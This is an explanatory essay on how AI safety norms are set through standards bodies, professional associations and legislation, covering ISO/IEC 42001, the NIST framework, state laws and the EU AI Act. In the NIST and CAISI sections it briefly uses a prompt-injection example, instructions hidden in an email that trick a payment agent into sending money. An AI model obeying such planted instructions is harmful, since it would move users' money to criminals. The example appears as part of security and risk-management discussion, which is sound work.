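# Setting AI safety norms through standards bodies, professional associations or state regulation

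## How standards bodies, professions and governments make safety rules

AI safety norms are rules and shared expectations about how companies should test, secure, release and monitor artificial intelligence systems to prevent serious harm. Several kinds of organisation write them. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), run committees that agree on technical documents called standards. Professional associations set rules of conduct for members of one occupation. Governments pass statutes and enforce them through regulators and courts. Companies must follow the statutes that cover them, but they can ignore a standard unless a law or contract makes it binding.

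A group that wants safer AI but has limited money and only a handful of experts has to decide how to use them. It can place people on standards committees and support engineers who want their professions to take safety seriously, or it can hire lawyers and press for a statute. A small group cannot do much of both, because the work calls for different people and an expert who joins a committee may be there for years. The two routes also overlap, because legislators often leave the details of a law to a standards committee. A group can therefore win its statute but have no seat on the committee that decides the details.

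### How a committee writes a standard

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business lobby, defines standards in *AI governance and standards* (2025) as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, makes a distinction that is important for safety, between standards that require a procedure, such as an impact assessment, and standards that set a target for the result, such as a level of safety the system must reach. Auditors can check a procedure fairly easily, but a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous system. Targets measure what people care about more directly, but they are hard to audit and companies may game them. Schiff adds that even the international documents on testing AI for robustness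 and bias often don't set precise numerical thresholds.

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and its procedure is broadly typical of the others. Someone proposes a new standard, and the national bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on it. According to ISO, at least five of the committee's participating members (the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part) must support the project and nominate experts for it. A working group of experts, led by a convener, then writes the draft. The experts act as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Once they agree on a text, the committee's national bodies comment and vote on it, in several rounds if necessary, until they reach consensus. Consensus means roughly that no important group still opposes the text on a point of substance, so it doesn't require unanimity.

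The draft then goes to every ISO member body for another three-month vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If it also passes a final two-month yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds, ISO publishes the standard. For example, if all 30 of a committee's participating members vote, along with 18 other countries, the draft needs 20 of the 30 in favour and fails if 13 of the 48 vote against it. A minority, including countries that had no part in the drafting, can therefore block a standard that most countries want. The ballots on the proposal, the draft and the final text take eight months in total, not counting the time experts spend writing and revising.

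Most of the influence probably lies in the working group, because its members choose the wording. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide to the process, notes that ISO and the British Standards Institution later publish their drafts for comment, while some other bodies show them only to members or selected stakeholders. At ISO, these public comments inform each country's vote. But by this stage other people have already negotiated the text, so each change an advocate proposes threatens a compromise. The next chance to change the standard may be years away, since standards bodies generally review each one at least once every five years, though AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need more frequent revision. Some bodies also charge for copies of the finished document, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company has promised.

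The experts' employers usually pay their salaries and travel, and some national bodies also charge a fee for a committee seat. A large technology company can afford to send several people for years, while a charity with four staff that sends one person gives up a quarter of its workforce. Poorer countries have the same difficulty on a larger scale, and ISO has responded with "twinning" partnerships, in which one national body helps another build capacity. The voting rules do not favour companies, but safety experts still need someone to pay for them to attend.

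A rule-making body is captured when it serves the firms it is meant to constrain. Schiff warns that when legislators hand questions to standards bodies, responsibility moves from people who answer to the public to "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured) technical bodies". A committee full of company employees is grounds for suspicion but not proof of capture, because companies know how their systems work and a committee without them might write useless rules. Better evidence would be a rule that was weaker than the body's mandate required in the places where companies had asked for it to be weaker. Regulators can also be captured, so passing a statute does not remove the problem.

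Businesses also complain about who takes part. ICC objects that some participants use standards projects to promote their own policy or trade interests. An AI safety group on a committee would presumably count as one of them and should expect some resistance to the idea that its concerns belong in a technical document.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A published standard has power only when a person or organisation outside the committee that wrote it decides to rely on it. This can happen in several ways.

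Purchasing is the simplest way to get suppliers to follow a standard. A buyer writes the standard into a contract, and a supplier who wants the sale has to comply. ICC urges governments to do this in their own procurement instead of inventing separate requirements, and it notes that governance standards can make commercial contracts easier to write. A government that buys a lot of software can influence a market this way without passing a law. But the contract binds only the supplier who signed it, and a buyer who badly wants the product can waive the clause.

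Insurers can apply similar pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when a company does not follow a recognised standard. This works best where accidents are frequent enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers have no past losses to draw on for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and they can exclude it from the policy, which leaves the company with no new reason to be careful.

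A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what reasonable care looks like. A company that ignored the standard would have to justify doing so. Following common practice is not a complete defence, at least in American law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug operators did not supply radios. So a standard can raise what courts expect, and a court can also decide that a whole industry's practices are too lax. But negligence law applies only after someone has been harmed, and that person must then trace the harm to the company.

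A safe harbour rewards compliance by giving a company that followed a named standard or framework a legal defence or a presumption in its favour. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies sued over a data breach defend themselves by showing that they kept up a security programme in line with a recognised framework. A demanding framework can improve safety by giving companies a reason to do more than they otherwise would, but a weak one protects them from lawsuits while requiring very little.

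Standards gain the most force when a law cites them. According to Schiff, a voluntary standard cited in a statute can become mandatory in practice, because every other way of showing compliance is more expensive or less certain. The EU has a formal version of this, the presumption of conformity, for companies that follow certain European standards. ICC supports the approach but adds that a cited standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement, not extend it. This limit should matter to safety advocates, because a committee cannot use a cited standard to cover a danger that the statute leaves out.

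### What a statute can do, and why legislators still delegate

Only a legislature can pass a statute, usually with the approval of a president or governor. Once it is in force, regulators, prosecutors or, in some cases, injured people can take a company that breaks it to court, which can impose a penalty. A statute applies whether or not the company consents. This is its main advantage over a voluntary standard, since the company that refuses to adopt one may well be the one that most needs a rule.

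Statutes are less permanent than people sometimes assume. The legislature that passed a statute can repeal it after an election, a higher level of government in a federal system may override it, and courts may strike it down. A government can also keep a law it dislikes but give the regulator no money, which attracts much less attention than a repeal. A standards committee can revise or withdraw its standard, and few people outside the industry are likely to notice.

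Statutes also rarely contain the technical detail. Schiff cites an analysis of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 which found that more than 99% delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. Legislators go further when they hand the detail to private standards bodies, and Hennessy and Mügge explain why in *European standardization in flux*. Standards committees have expertise that legislators lack, and they can update a document more easily than a parliament can amend a law. A less flattering reason is that a technical committee can settle a sensitive question away from public scrutiny. This can help or hurt a safety group. A committee may reach a sensible answer that a parliament would have fought over for years, but if it reaches a bad one, there is no vote for which anyone can be held to account.

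Governments can still influence the bodies to which they delegate rule-making. Hennessy and Mügge describe tools ranging from hard ones, such as legal conditions and the withdrawal of authority, to soft ones, such as funding, persuasion and public criticism. Governments run some standards bodies, as in China, so standards and state rules differ in degree rather than in kind.

The threat of a law influences private rules even when no law passes. Schiff describes companies racing to shape their own rules to forestall heavier ones, and Hennessy and Mügge note that private rule-making always takes place under the possibility of public intervention. If companies adopt a voluntary safety standard while a legislature is debating a bill, the people who lobbied for the bill may have done more to bring about the standard than the people who wrote the standard. Counting the voluntary rules that companies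 adopted and the statutes that failed would then make lobbying look less effective than it was.

### What a profession can do to its members

Professional associations oversee individuals, while standards and statutes mostly apply to companies. An association can publish a code of ethics, investigate complaints, and reprimand or expel members. It can also support members who refuse to do something dangerous. This support may matter more than the discipline, because an engineer who objects alone is easy to replace.

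How much expulsion from a professional association hurts a member depends partly on whether the law requires a licence to practise. Where it does, losing the licence can end a career, but the association and the licensing authority are often separate. A doctor expelled from the American Medical Association can still treat patients, because state medical boards control licences. In occupations that anyone may enter, which in most places include software engineering, a person who loses membership can keep working. Licensing also restricts employers, because when a licensed professional refuses a task that requires a licence, the employer cannot simply give it to someone without one.

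So a profession's strongest sanction, like a standard's, comes from a statute. The profession itself judges what good practice is and, if things go well, builds a culture in which people follow it when nobody is checking.

### An older argument for starting outside the state

A well-known early version of the idea of winning over committees and professions before the government comes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist leader. He wrote a set of notebooks in prison between 1929 and 1935, partly to work out why the Russian revolution had not spread to the West. He concluded that Western states were backed by a sturdy civil society, meaning institutions such as schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, so a direct assault on the state, a "war of manoeuvre", would fail there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains the alternative, a "war of position",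 as gradually winning strongholds and building consent across civil society before anyone takes formal power. In *Selections from Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci wrote that a group "can, and indeed must" lead before it wins government. But he dismissed the hope that persuasion alone would be enough as "empty and inconclusive economic moralism".

Levy and Egan (2003), in *A neo-Gramscian approach to corporate political strategy*, applied these ideas to the international negotiations on greenhouse gases and the responses of American and European oil and car companies. They treat corporate power as resting on organisation and ideas as well as money, which leaves weaker groups some room to contest it. But companies also organise and try to shape ideas. Levy, in *U.S. Business Strategies and Climate Change*, describes them coordinating through an ICC working group and the Global Climate Coalition,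 an industry association, and becoming more active in the UN panel that assesses climate science while some business groups cast doubt on that science. Levy (2008), in *Political Contestation in Global Production Networks*, adds that when challengers win something, such as an industry code of conduct, the companies' accommodation often strengthens the dominant firms' legitimacy and market position. These studies don't test whether the slow route works better than pushing for legislation, but they give a reason to ask how a large company benefits whenever it welcomes a safety standard.

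### Concentrated industries and five questions for each case

In a concentrated industry, a few firms account for most of the output or capability. Economists usually measure concentration by market share. For AI safety, capability is often the better measure, because a company with modest sales could still build one of the most dangerous systems.

Industry concentration affects both voluntary rules and state regulation without clearly favouring either. A few firms can agree on a rule more easily than hundreds can, and a regulator has fewer companies to watch. But those firms may employ most of the people who understand the technology, which gives them a strong position on any committee and in any legislative hearing. If one of them leaves a voluntary agreement, the agreement no longer covers a large part of the industry.

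Comparing such different arrangements requires asking the same things of each. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who had influence? A list of participants is only a start, since an organisation can attend every meeting and change nothing. Successive drafts are better evidence, where they exist.
2. What does the rule demand? A duty to publish a safety plan is much lighter than a duty to meet a safety threshold, and a rule of either kind may leave the company to write its own test.
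3. Whom does it bind? This includes who can enforce the rule, and whether a company can escape by declining to sign or by falling just below a size limit.
4. How fast did it come? The useful date is the one on which companies had to change what they did, which may be years after a committee published its standard or a legislature passed its bill.
5. Did it hold when it became costly? Most companies can keep a promise that costs them nothing. The informative moments come when compliance would delay a product or hand an advantage to a competitor, and a rule that has never faced such a moment has not yet shown whether it works.

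## Voluntary standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST risk framework

People who worried about advanced AI advocated standards work several years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argued that governments competing for AI companies might weaken their rules, and that no effective global governance existed to prevent this. Standards bodies, however, already existed, knew how to settle disagreements between experts, and could spread a rule across borders without a new treaty. Cihon also thought a single researcher could have unusual influence on a committee, because committee members write the standard, while an expert who testifies to a legislature can only give advice.

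Cihon's report separates standards that companies want to adopt from standards that somebody has to make them follow. He calls the first kind network standards. Phone manufacturers, for example, adopt connection standards without much pressure because a phone is worth more if it can call other phones. He calls the second kind enforced standards. A factory that cuts its pollution pays for the cuts while its neighbours get most of the benefit, so a pollution standard needs a regulator, a customer or a certifier behind it. Most AI safety standards are also enforced standards. He expected safety in basic research to be especially hard to standardise, because the further a practice is from an ordinary sale, the less customers can do to demand it. This is a problem for anyone worried about the most capable models, since a company trains and tests them, and may use them internally, before it sells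 anything.

Cihon's most encouraging example was ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their effect on the environment. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though the whole process could cost over $100,000 per facility. So companies will sometimes pay a lot to follow a voluntary standard. But the number of certifications doesn't measure how much pollution the standard prevented, and Cihon conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems. He expected AI standards to be a partial solution at best.

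O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung took up the argument in an Effective Altruism Forum essay about transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did). They focused mostly on timing. In the United States, industry experts often agree on good practices first, a private standards body turns some of these into a standard, and legislators or regulators then cite it when they need a technical requirement. If nobody has written down good safety practices by then, legislators will probably cite whatever is available. On this view, even people who care only about statutes have a reason to work on standards.

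O'Keefe and his co-authors presented this as a description of how American regulation works, not as the best way to do it, and listed industry capture, slowness and reduced democratic accountability among the downsides. They also noted that American antitrust law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, so competing AI companies can cooperate on safety through a standards body with less legal risk than through a private arrangement. They doubted that the existing bodies could do the job and suggested that safety researchers might need to build a new one, with free documents and very fast updates, which they thought would take several years.

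### The claim that standards beat regulation

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, go further and argue that private standards would govern AI better than traditional regulation. They say standards should fairly be compared with regulation as it exists in practice, and that standards do better on governance architecture, stakeholder involvement, agility and scale. They also concede a drawback under each heading.

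Mueller and Yoo use "governance architecture" to mean that nobody imposes the rule from above. Several standards can compete, and companies adopt the one that works best, much as they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. When a regulator mandates a bad specification, every company has to follow it until the regulator changes it. But under the voluntary approach, companies can also adopt no standard at all. Mueller and Yoo admit that a standard against algorithmic bias might not help a company's profits in the short term, and that companies might gravitate towards whichever body has the weakest rules. They answer that the threat of regulation, existing law on discrimination and negligence, and the fear of a public backlash will still restrain companies.

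This answer is a significant concession, because the threat of regulation works only while somebody keeps pressing for statutes. Wi-Fi is also a poor guide to safety standards, because it is a network standard in Cihon's sense and manufacturers wanted one anyway.

The argument for involving stakeholders is that the people who build AI know the most about it. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries as high as $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which no regulator can match. But companies can use this knowledge to steer a standard towards their own interests, and less technical participants may not notice. Mueller and Yoo reply that regulators have the same problem, and cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups. They add that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and so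 can check one another. That seems right for questions such as technical formats, but it is less reassuring for safety, where they may all prefer light requirements.

Mueller and Yoo's most practical suggestion is to require consensus within each group of stakeholders, rather than across the whole committee. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them oppose a draft, the committee can still declare consensus as long as nearly everyone else supports it and has made a genuine effort to deal with the objections. The proposed rule would give civil society a veto. A safety group with one seat would have far more influence, but so would an industry that wanted to block a strict standard.

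Mueller and Yoo illustrate the need for agility with laws that regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set this threshold at 10^26 operations. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with considerably less computing power. A legislature would have needed a formal process to respond, while a standards body can in principle move faster. But a committee can also move too early. In the 1980s, ISO carefully planned a set of networking standards with the support of many governments, but these lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tested in working systems. Opening a committee to more people also slows it down, though it makes the committee more legitimate.

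The last advantage of voluntary standards is that a company can follow one international standard everywhere, while a statute normally applies only within its own jurisdiction. Mueller and Yoo concede that governments will try to influence these standards for strategic reasons. They also concede that a treaty might harmonise national rules more effectively, though they doubt that countries could agree on one. And they accept that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does, because a system built to one country's requirements can work alongside a system built to another's.

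The comparison between standards bodies and regulation is weaker because some of the standards bodies in it don't exist yet. Mueller and Yoo rely on better institutional design to control capture and widen participation, but they say that several of the bodies now writing AI standards "leave much to be desired". ISO and IEC give independent experts no formal way to take part directly, and their committees usually sell the finished standards. Regulation would also look better if the comparison assumed that regulation's main faults had been fixed.

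### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how a particular model must perform. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can adopt it, from a bank to a frontier developer.

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for carrying it out. The company then writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its systems against them and decides what to do about the risks it finds. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, incident reporting and suppliers, and the company must record which it applies and justify leaving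 out the others. Finally, it audits itself, has its managers review the results and corrects any problems.

An outside certification body checks all this in two stages. It first reads the documents, then examines whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

None of these steps sets a level of safety. Two companies could both meet the standard with very different limits on how often their models give useful help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen. One might refuse to release a model that does so in more than one in 100,000 attempts, while the other accepts one in ten. Both could comply if they had written down their criteria, tested their models and followed their own procedures. An auditor might well question the second company's judgement, but the standard sets no maximum rate.

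One reason to leave the number out is that a threshold that made sense for a pathogen would be irrelevant to a bank that uses AI to sort loan applications. Another is that nobody can reliably measure many AI risks. Mueller and Yoo make a similar point against regulation that sets performance targets, because AI risks "often resist simple performance metrics". But a standards committee faces the same difficulty. That explains why the committee wrote a process standard, but it doesn't make the standard any more useful for identifying a dangerous model.

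Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four of its AI services in November 2024, and the frontier developer Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, also mention the Indian technology company Infosys, but the standards experts they interviewed described such adoption as the exception. The experts said companies had little incentive to adopt most international AI standards and felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and governments.

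A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within the scope the company chose. This has some value because a company that has written down its risk criteria will find it harder to ignore them quietly, and its records may help an employee who objects or a court that later asks what the company knew. The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe, and a customer who assumes it does is mistaken. In the EU, the presumption of conformity with the AI Act will come from European standards, and Roberts and Ziosi report that international standards were inadequate for the Act in some areas.

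Outsiders can't easily check how much the companies shaped the standard. Roberts and Ziosi note that very little public data exists on who proposes and drafts international standards. ISO also charges for the text. Mueller and Yoo give the price as 199 Swiss francs, or about $250 in July 2025.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had required the framework in a law passed at the start of 2021. The framework is voluntary and free to download, and NIST does not certify companies against it or penalise those that ignore it.

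The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions. Suppose a company is preparing to release an AI agent that can read emails and make payments on a user's behalf. Under "govern", the company decides who is responsible for the agent's risks and who can stop its release. Under "map", it sets out what the agent is for, who might use it and what could go wrong, such as a criminal hiding instructions in an email to trick the agent into sending money. Under "measure", it tests how often this trick works and keeps track of risks it can't yet measure. Under "manage", it ranks the risks, decides whether to fix the agent, accept the danger or cancel the release, and plans for incidents after release. Governing continues throughout, and the company is supposed to repeat the other three functions as the agent changes.

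The framework breaks these functions down into 72 more specific outcomes, but it lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate. It does advise companies to safely stop developing and deploying any system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. If companies reliably followed this advice, it would seriously constrain frontier development. But each company decides for itself whether a risk is catastrophic and whether it has managed it, and it makes both decisions when stopping would cost it the most money.

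Mueller and Yoo, who favor standards much more than most people do, describe NIST's work as "at most, only a first step". They complain that Americans tend to treat the framework as a complete answer to AI governance, when NIST never meant it to cover many of the technical questions. The framework gives people inside a company a shared vocabulary and a reasonable list of risks to consider, but no way to judge whether a given test result is good enough.

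### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

Two states tried to give the voluntary NIST framework some legal force. The first was Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law required companies that used these systems to run a risk management programme, and named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed one of the two documents or an equivalent.

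This was more or less the path that O'Keefe and his co-authors had described, from good practice to standard to law, but it didn't last. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts how the governor and other leaders called for changes immediately after the bill became law, and how the legislature couldn't agree on any and postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. The governor appointed a working group in October 2025. In March 2026 the group proposed a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word.

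Companies also challenged the law in court, and a federal judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the case went ahead, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. The governor signed it on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will never take effect. That law never required any company to follow the NIST framework, and no company used its safe harbour.

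The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 and is mostly about disclosure. A company must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome "to the extent commercially reasonable". LawFuel lists risk management programmes based on NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 among the duties the legislature removed from the earlier act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the general duty of care and the impact assessments tied to the safe harbour are also gone. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*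 (2026) warned that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start date.

Texas has kept its safe harbour. The governor signed the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with the NIST framework among the defences. Another legal summary, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, specifies the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile (a 2024 supplement to the main framework) or another recognised framework. To use this defence, a company that follows the framework must also have discovered the violation itself. The framework counts because it makes the company's internal review a credible way of finding problems.

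The Texas law offers companies a real defence but requires little of them. For private companies, it mostly bans AI systems that somebody builds or releases with a harmful intention, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Few companies set out to do these things, and those that do are unlikely to have a careful risk programme. The state must also give a company time to correct a violation before it sues, and it can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so a dangerous model still being tested would be exempt. Because an ordinary developer faces little liability in Texas, the safe harbour is worth little to it. Neither state wrote its law with catastrophic risks in mind, and other states have since passed separate laws for frontier developers.

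When the Texas governor signed the bill, he also told state agencies to make sure that Texas doesn't lose federal money if federal law ends up forbidding states to enforce their own AI rules. The federal government can also influence the defence less visibly. Texas relies on the most recent version of a NIST document, so whoever controls NIST can change what counts as good practice in Texas without the Texas Legislature's approval. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. Those deletions matter little for catastrophic risk, but a later president could order ones that matter more.

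### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after a 2023 executive order, to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. Researchers hoped that it and similar institutes in other countries would supply the technical knowledge that standards committees lacked. One paper on this idea, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), observed that people who call for standards on frontier AI often don't make clear what they mean by "standards".

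In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He didn't need Congress's approval because no statute had established it. Lutnick said that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security", and he gave CAISI a mandate that put more emphasis on American competitiveness. CAISI is the government's main contact for AI companies that want their systems tested, and it works with them on voluntary standards and guidelines. It evaluates American and foreign systems, focusing on demonstrable risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad, including by opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

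CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements and still studies some of the most serious dangers, so the break was smaller than the name change can suggest. But a safety group that had spent two years building a relationship with the institute would have seen the institute's priorities change in a single announcement. Standards are only partly protected from elections in the United States, where a government agency wrote the best-known framework. This weakens the argument, sometimes made for standards, that they are less exposed to elections than legislation is.

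CAISI's main standards work in 2026 concerns AI agents. In January it asked companies and researchers how to secure them, including against hidden instructions that could trick an agent into making a payment. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and on how an agent proves its identity. Companies have commercial reasons to want much of this, because customers won't let an agent handle money if anyone can hijack or impersonate it, so these standards have a better chance of adoption than most safety standards. For the same reason, we can learn little from the initiative about whether companies would accept a voluntary standard that required them to delay a profitable model.

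### What fifty standards experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi, two researchers at Oxford, provide the best direct evidence on how the formal committees cope with advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts, deliberately chosen from different positions: people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people who work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in companies and governments. Committee members have an interest in recommending committees, and one interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO", so it was important to interview people outside the committees as well.

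The interviews focused on standards for fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Roberts and Ziosi chose this case because it was complex but fairly well studied, and they don't claim that it represents every AI issue. Their findings about procedure probably apply fairly well to other subjects, but those about ethical disagreement may depend more on the topic.

Speed was the clearest problem. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and developers may update a language model many times in that time. ISO has faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi judge that these are still slow for AI, and that they increase the risk of capture because the committee examines the text less closely. This weakens Mueller and Yoo's argument about agility. Private bodies may be freer than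 regulators to redesign their procedures, but the most prominent ones haven't used that freedom to become fast.

The committees are formally open. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had joined. But people from civil society, smaller companies and poorer countries often lack the resources to participate fully. One participant thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some interviewees also said that large companies place employees on several national committees. Since each country has one vote, this can give a single company influence over more than one vote.

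Interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards committees. Cihon had noticed the same thing in 2019. The interviewees explained that a company can build a language model without ISO, whereas an internet service has to use the internet's technical standards. These developers prefer to work through newer and faster organisations, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies. This is a serious limitation for safety advocates, who could spend 18 months learning a committee's procedures and then find that the companies they most wanted to influence weren't there.

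Value-laden questions caused a different difficulty. Standards committees expect people to argue on technical grounds, and many interviewees doubted that this works for fairness. One said it would be illegal in the UK to use a system designed around an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, which compares the rates at which employers select different groups. Committees have partly avoided the problem by staying abstract. One ISO/IEC report, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

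Catastrophic risk may be easier in one respect, since almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't help to start a pandemic. But people disagree about how small the chance of disaster must be before a company may release a useful model, and about who should bear the burden of proof. A committee that needs consensus among countries and companies will be tempted to leave such a number out. Whatever its committee's reasons, ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

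Efforts to include more people sometimes slowed the process. New members joined late and reopened questions the group had almost settled, or misunderstood the procedures. Roberts and Ziosi still want wider participation and suggest small, continuing grants and better training. Their evidence implies that steady attendance matters more than numbers. A safety organisation would probably do better to fund one person for several years than to send a different volunteer to each meeting.

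They conclude that the traditional bodies should write general rules for problems that are already fairly well understood, mostly through process and management standards, and should not try to "standardise the frontier". They would leave detailed tests of new capabilities to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes. For instance, a formal standard might require a developer to test for a certain danger, while a government institute maintains the test and updates it every few months.

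Roberts and Ziosi considered whether newer groups should replace the traditional bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, and rejected the idea. Companies needed common internet protocols for their own purposes but have weaker reasons to agree on strong safety rules, so the older bodies' links with governments and certifiers are still useful. The proposed division of labour makes sense but depends on reliable partners. An industry consortium answers to the companies that fund it, and the American institute's mandate was changed in 2025. Roberts and Ziosi also found that only some consortia had formal contacts with the ISO/IEC committees, and that government AI institutes had little connection with those committees.

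### Raising the floor

Cihon later noted a limit of his own proposal. Commenting on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, he wrote that standards can't easily influence "the vanguard". The leading organisations usually develop a good practice first, and a standard then spreads it to everyone else. Using a standard to push the leaders forward would depart from this pattern. He thought this was an obvious but not insurmountable problem for using standards on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

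A standard that mostly affects the thousands of companies behind the leaders can be useful even if only three or four companies can build the most dangerous systems. Those few matter most now, but a company that is a year behind them will, a year from now, have models roughly as capable as theirs are today, and it may have a much smaller safety team. A clear standard would save that company from having to work out good practice by itself. It would also help government buyers know what to ask for.

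Timing makes this harder. Suppose the followers are 12 months behind and a committee needs 24 months to write a standard. If the committee starts when the leaders first build a dangerous capability, the followers will have had it for a year before the standard appears. To publish before the followers catch up, the committee would have to start earlier, with less evidence about which precautions work. ISO's networking standards failed this way. General requirements, such as protecting a model from theft or giving somebody the authority to halt a release, are safer subjects for a standard because they are likely to remain useful when the models change.

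The value of spreading the leading developers' practices also depends on how good those practices are. If the leaders test too little, a standard based on what they do will make inadequate testing look responsible. A committee has no good practice to copy for problems that nobody has solved. The case for raising minimum standards is strongest for precautions that clearly work and that the best companies already take but others have not yet adopted.

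## The EU AI Act and its delayed technical standards

Colorado repealed its safe harbour before any company could use it, and the one in Texas gives companies very little protection. The European Union has tried a stronger version. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets legal requirements for AI systems in sensitive areas and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Companies that follow the resulting standards gain a legal advantage that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide. But the standards came late, which was part of the reason the EU postponed the requirements in 2026.

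The requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including those of the frontier developers, so this case offers little direct evidence about catastrophic risk. But it is the best example so far of what happens when a legislature passes an AI statute and leaves the technical details to a committee.

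### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU legislators have written product laws that state "essential requirements" in general terms, and standards bodies have worked out how companies can meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how this works for AI in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025.

The Commission starts with a standardisation request, which tells the standards bodies what legal requirements to cover and by when. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matched the final law. JTC 21, the committee the two bodies set up in 2021, writes the drafts. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, where national standards bodies and other interested parties comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the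 national bodies. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the Act. Suppose a regulator suspects that a company's software for ranking job applicants doesn't log its decisions properly. Without a cited standard, the company has to persuade the regulator that its approach to logging satisfies the Act. If the company has followed a cited standard on logging, the regulator has to presume that the software complies, and public authorities carry the burden of disproving it, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards. The regulator can still rebut the presumption with good enough evidence, and the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses.

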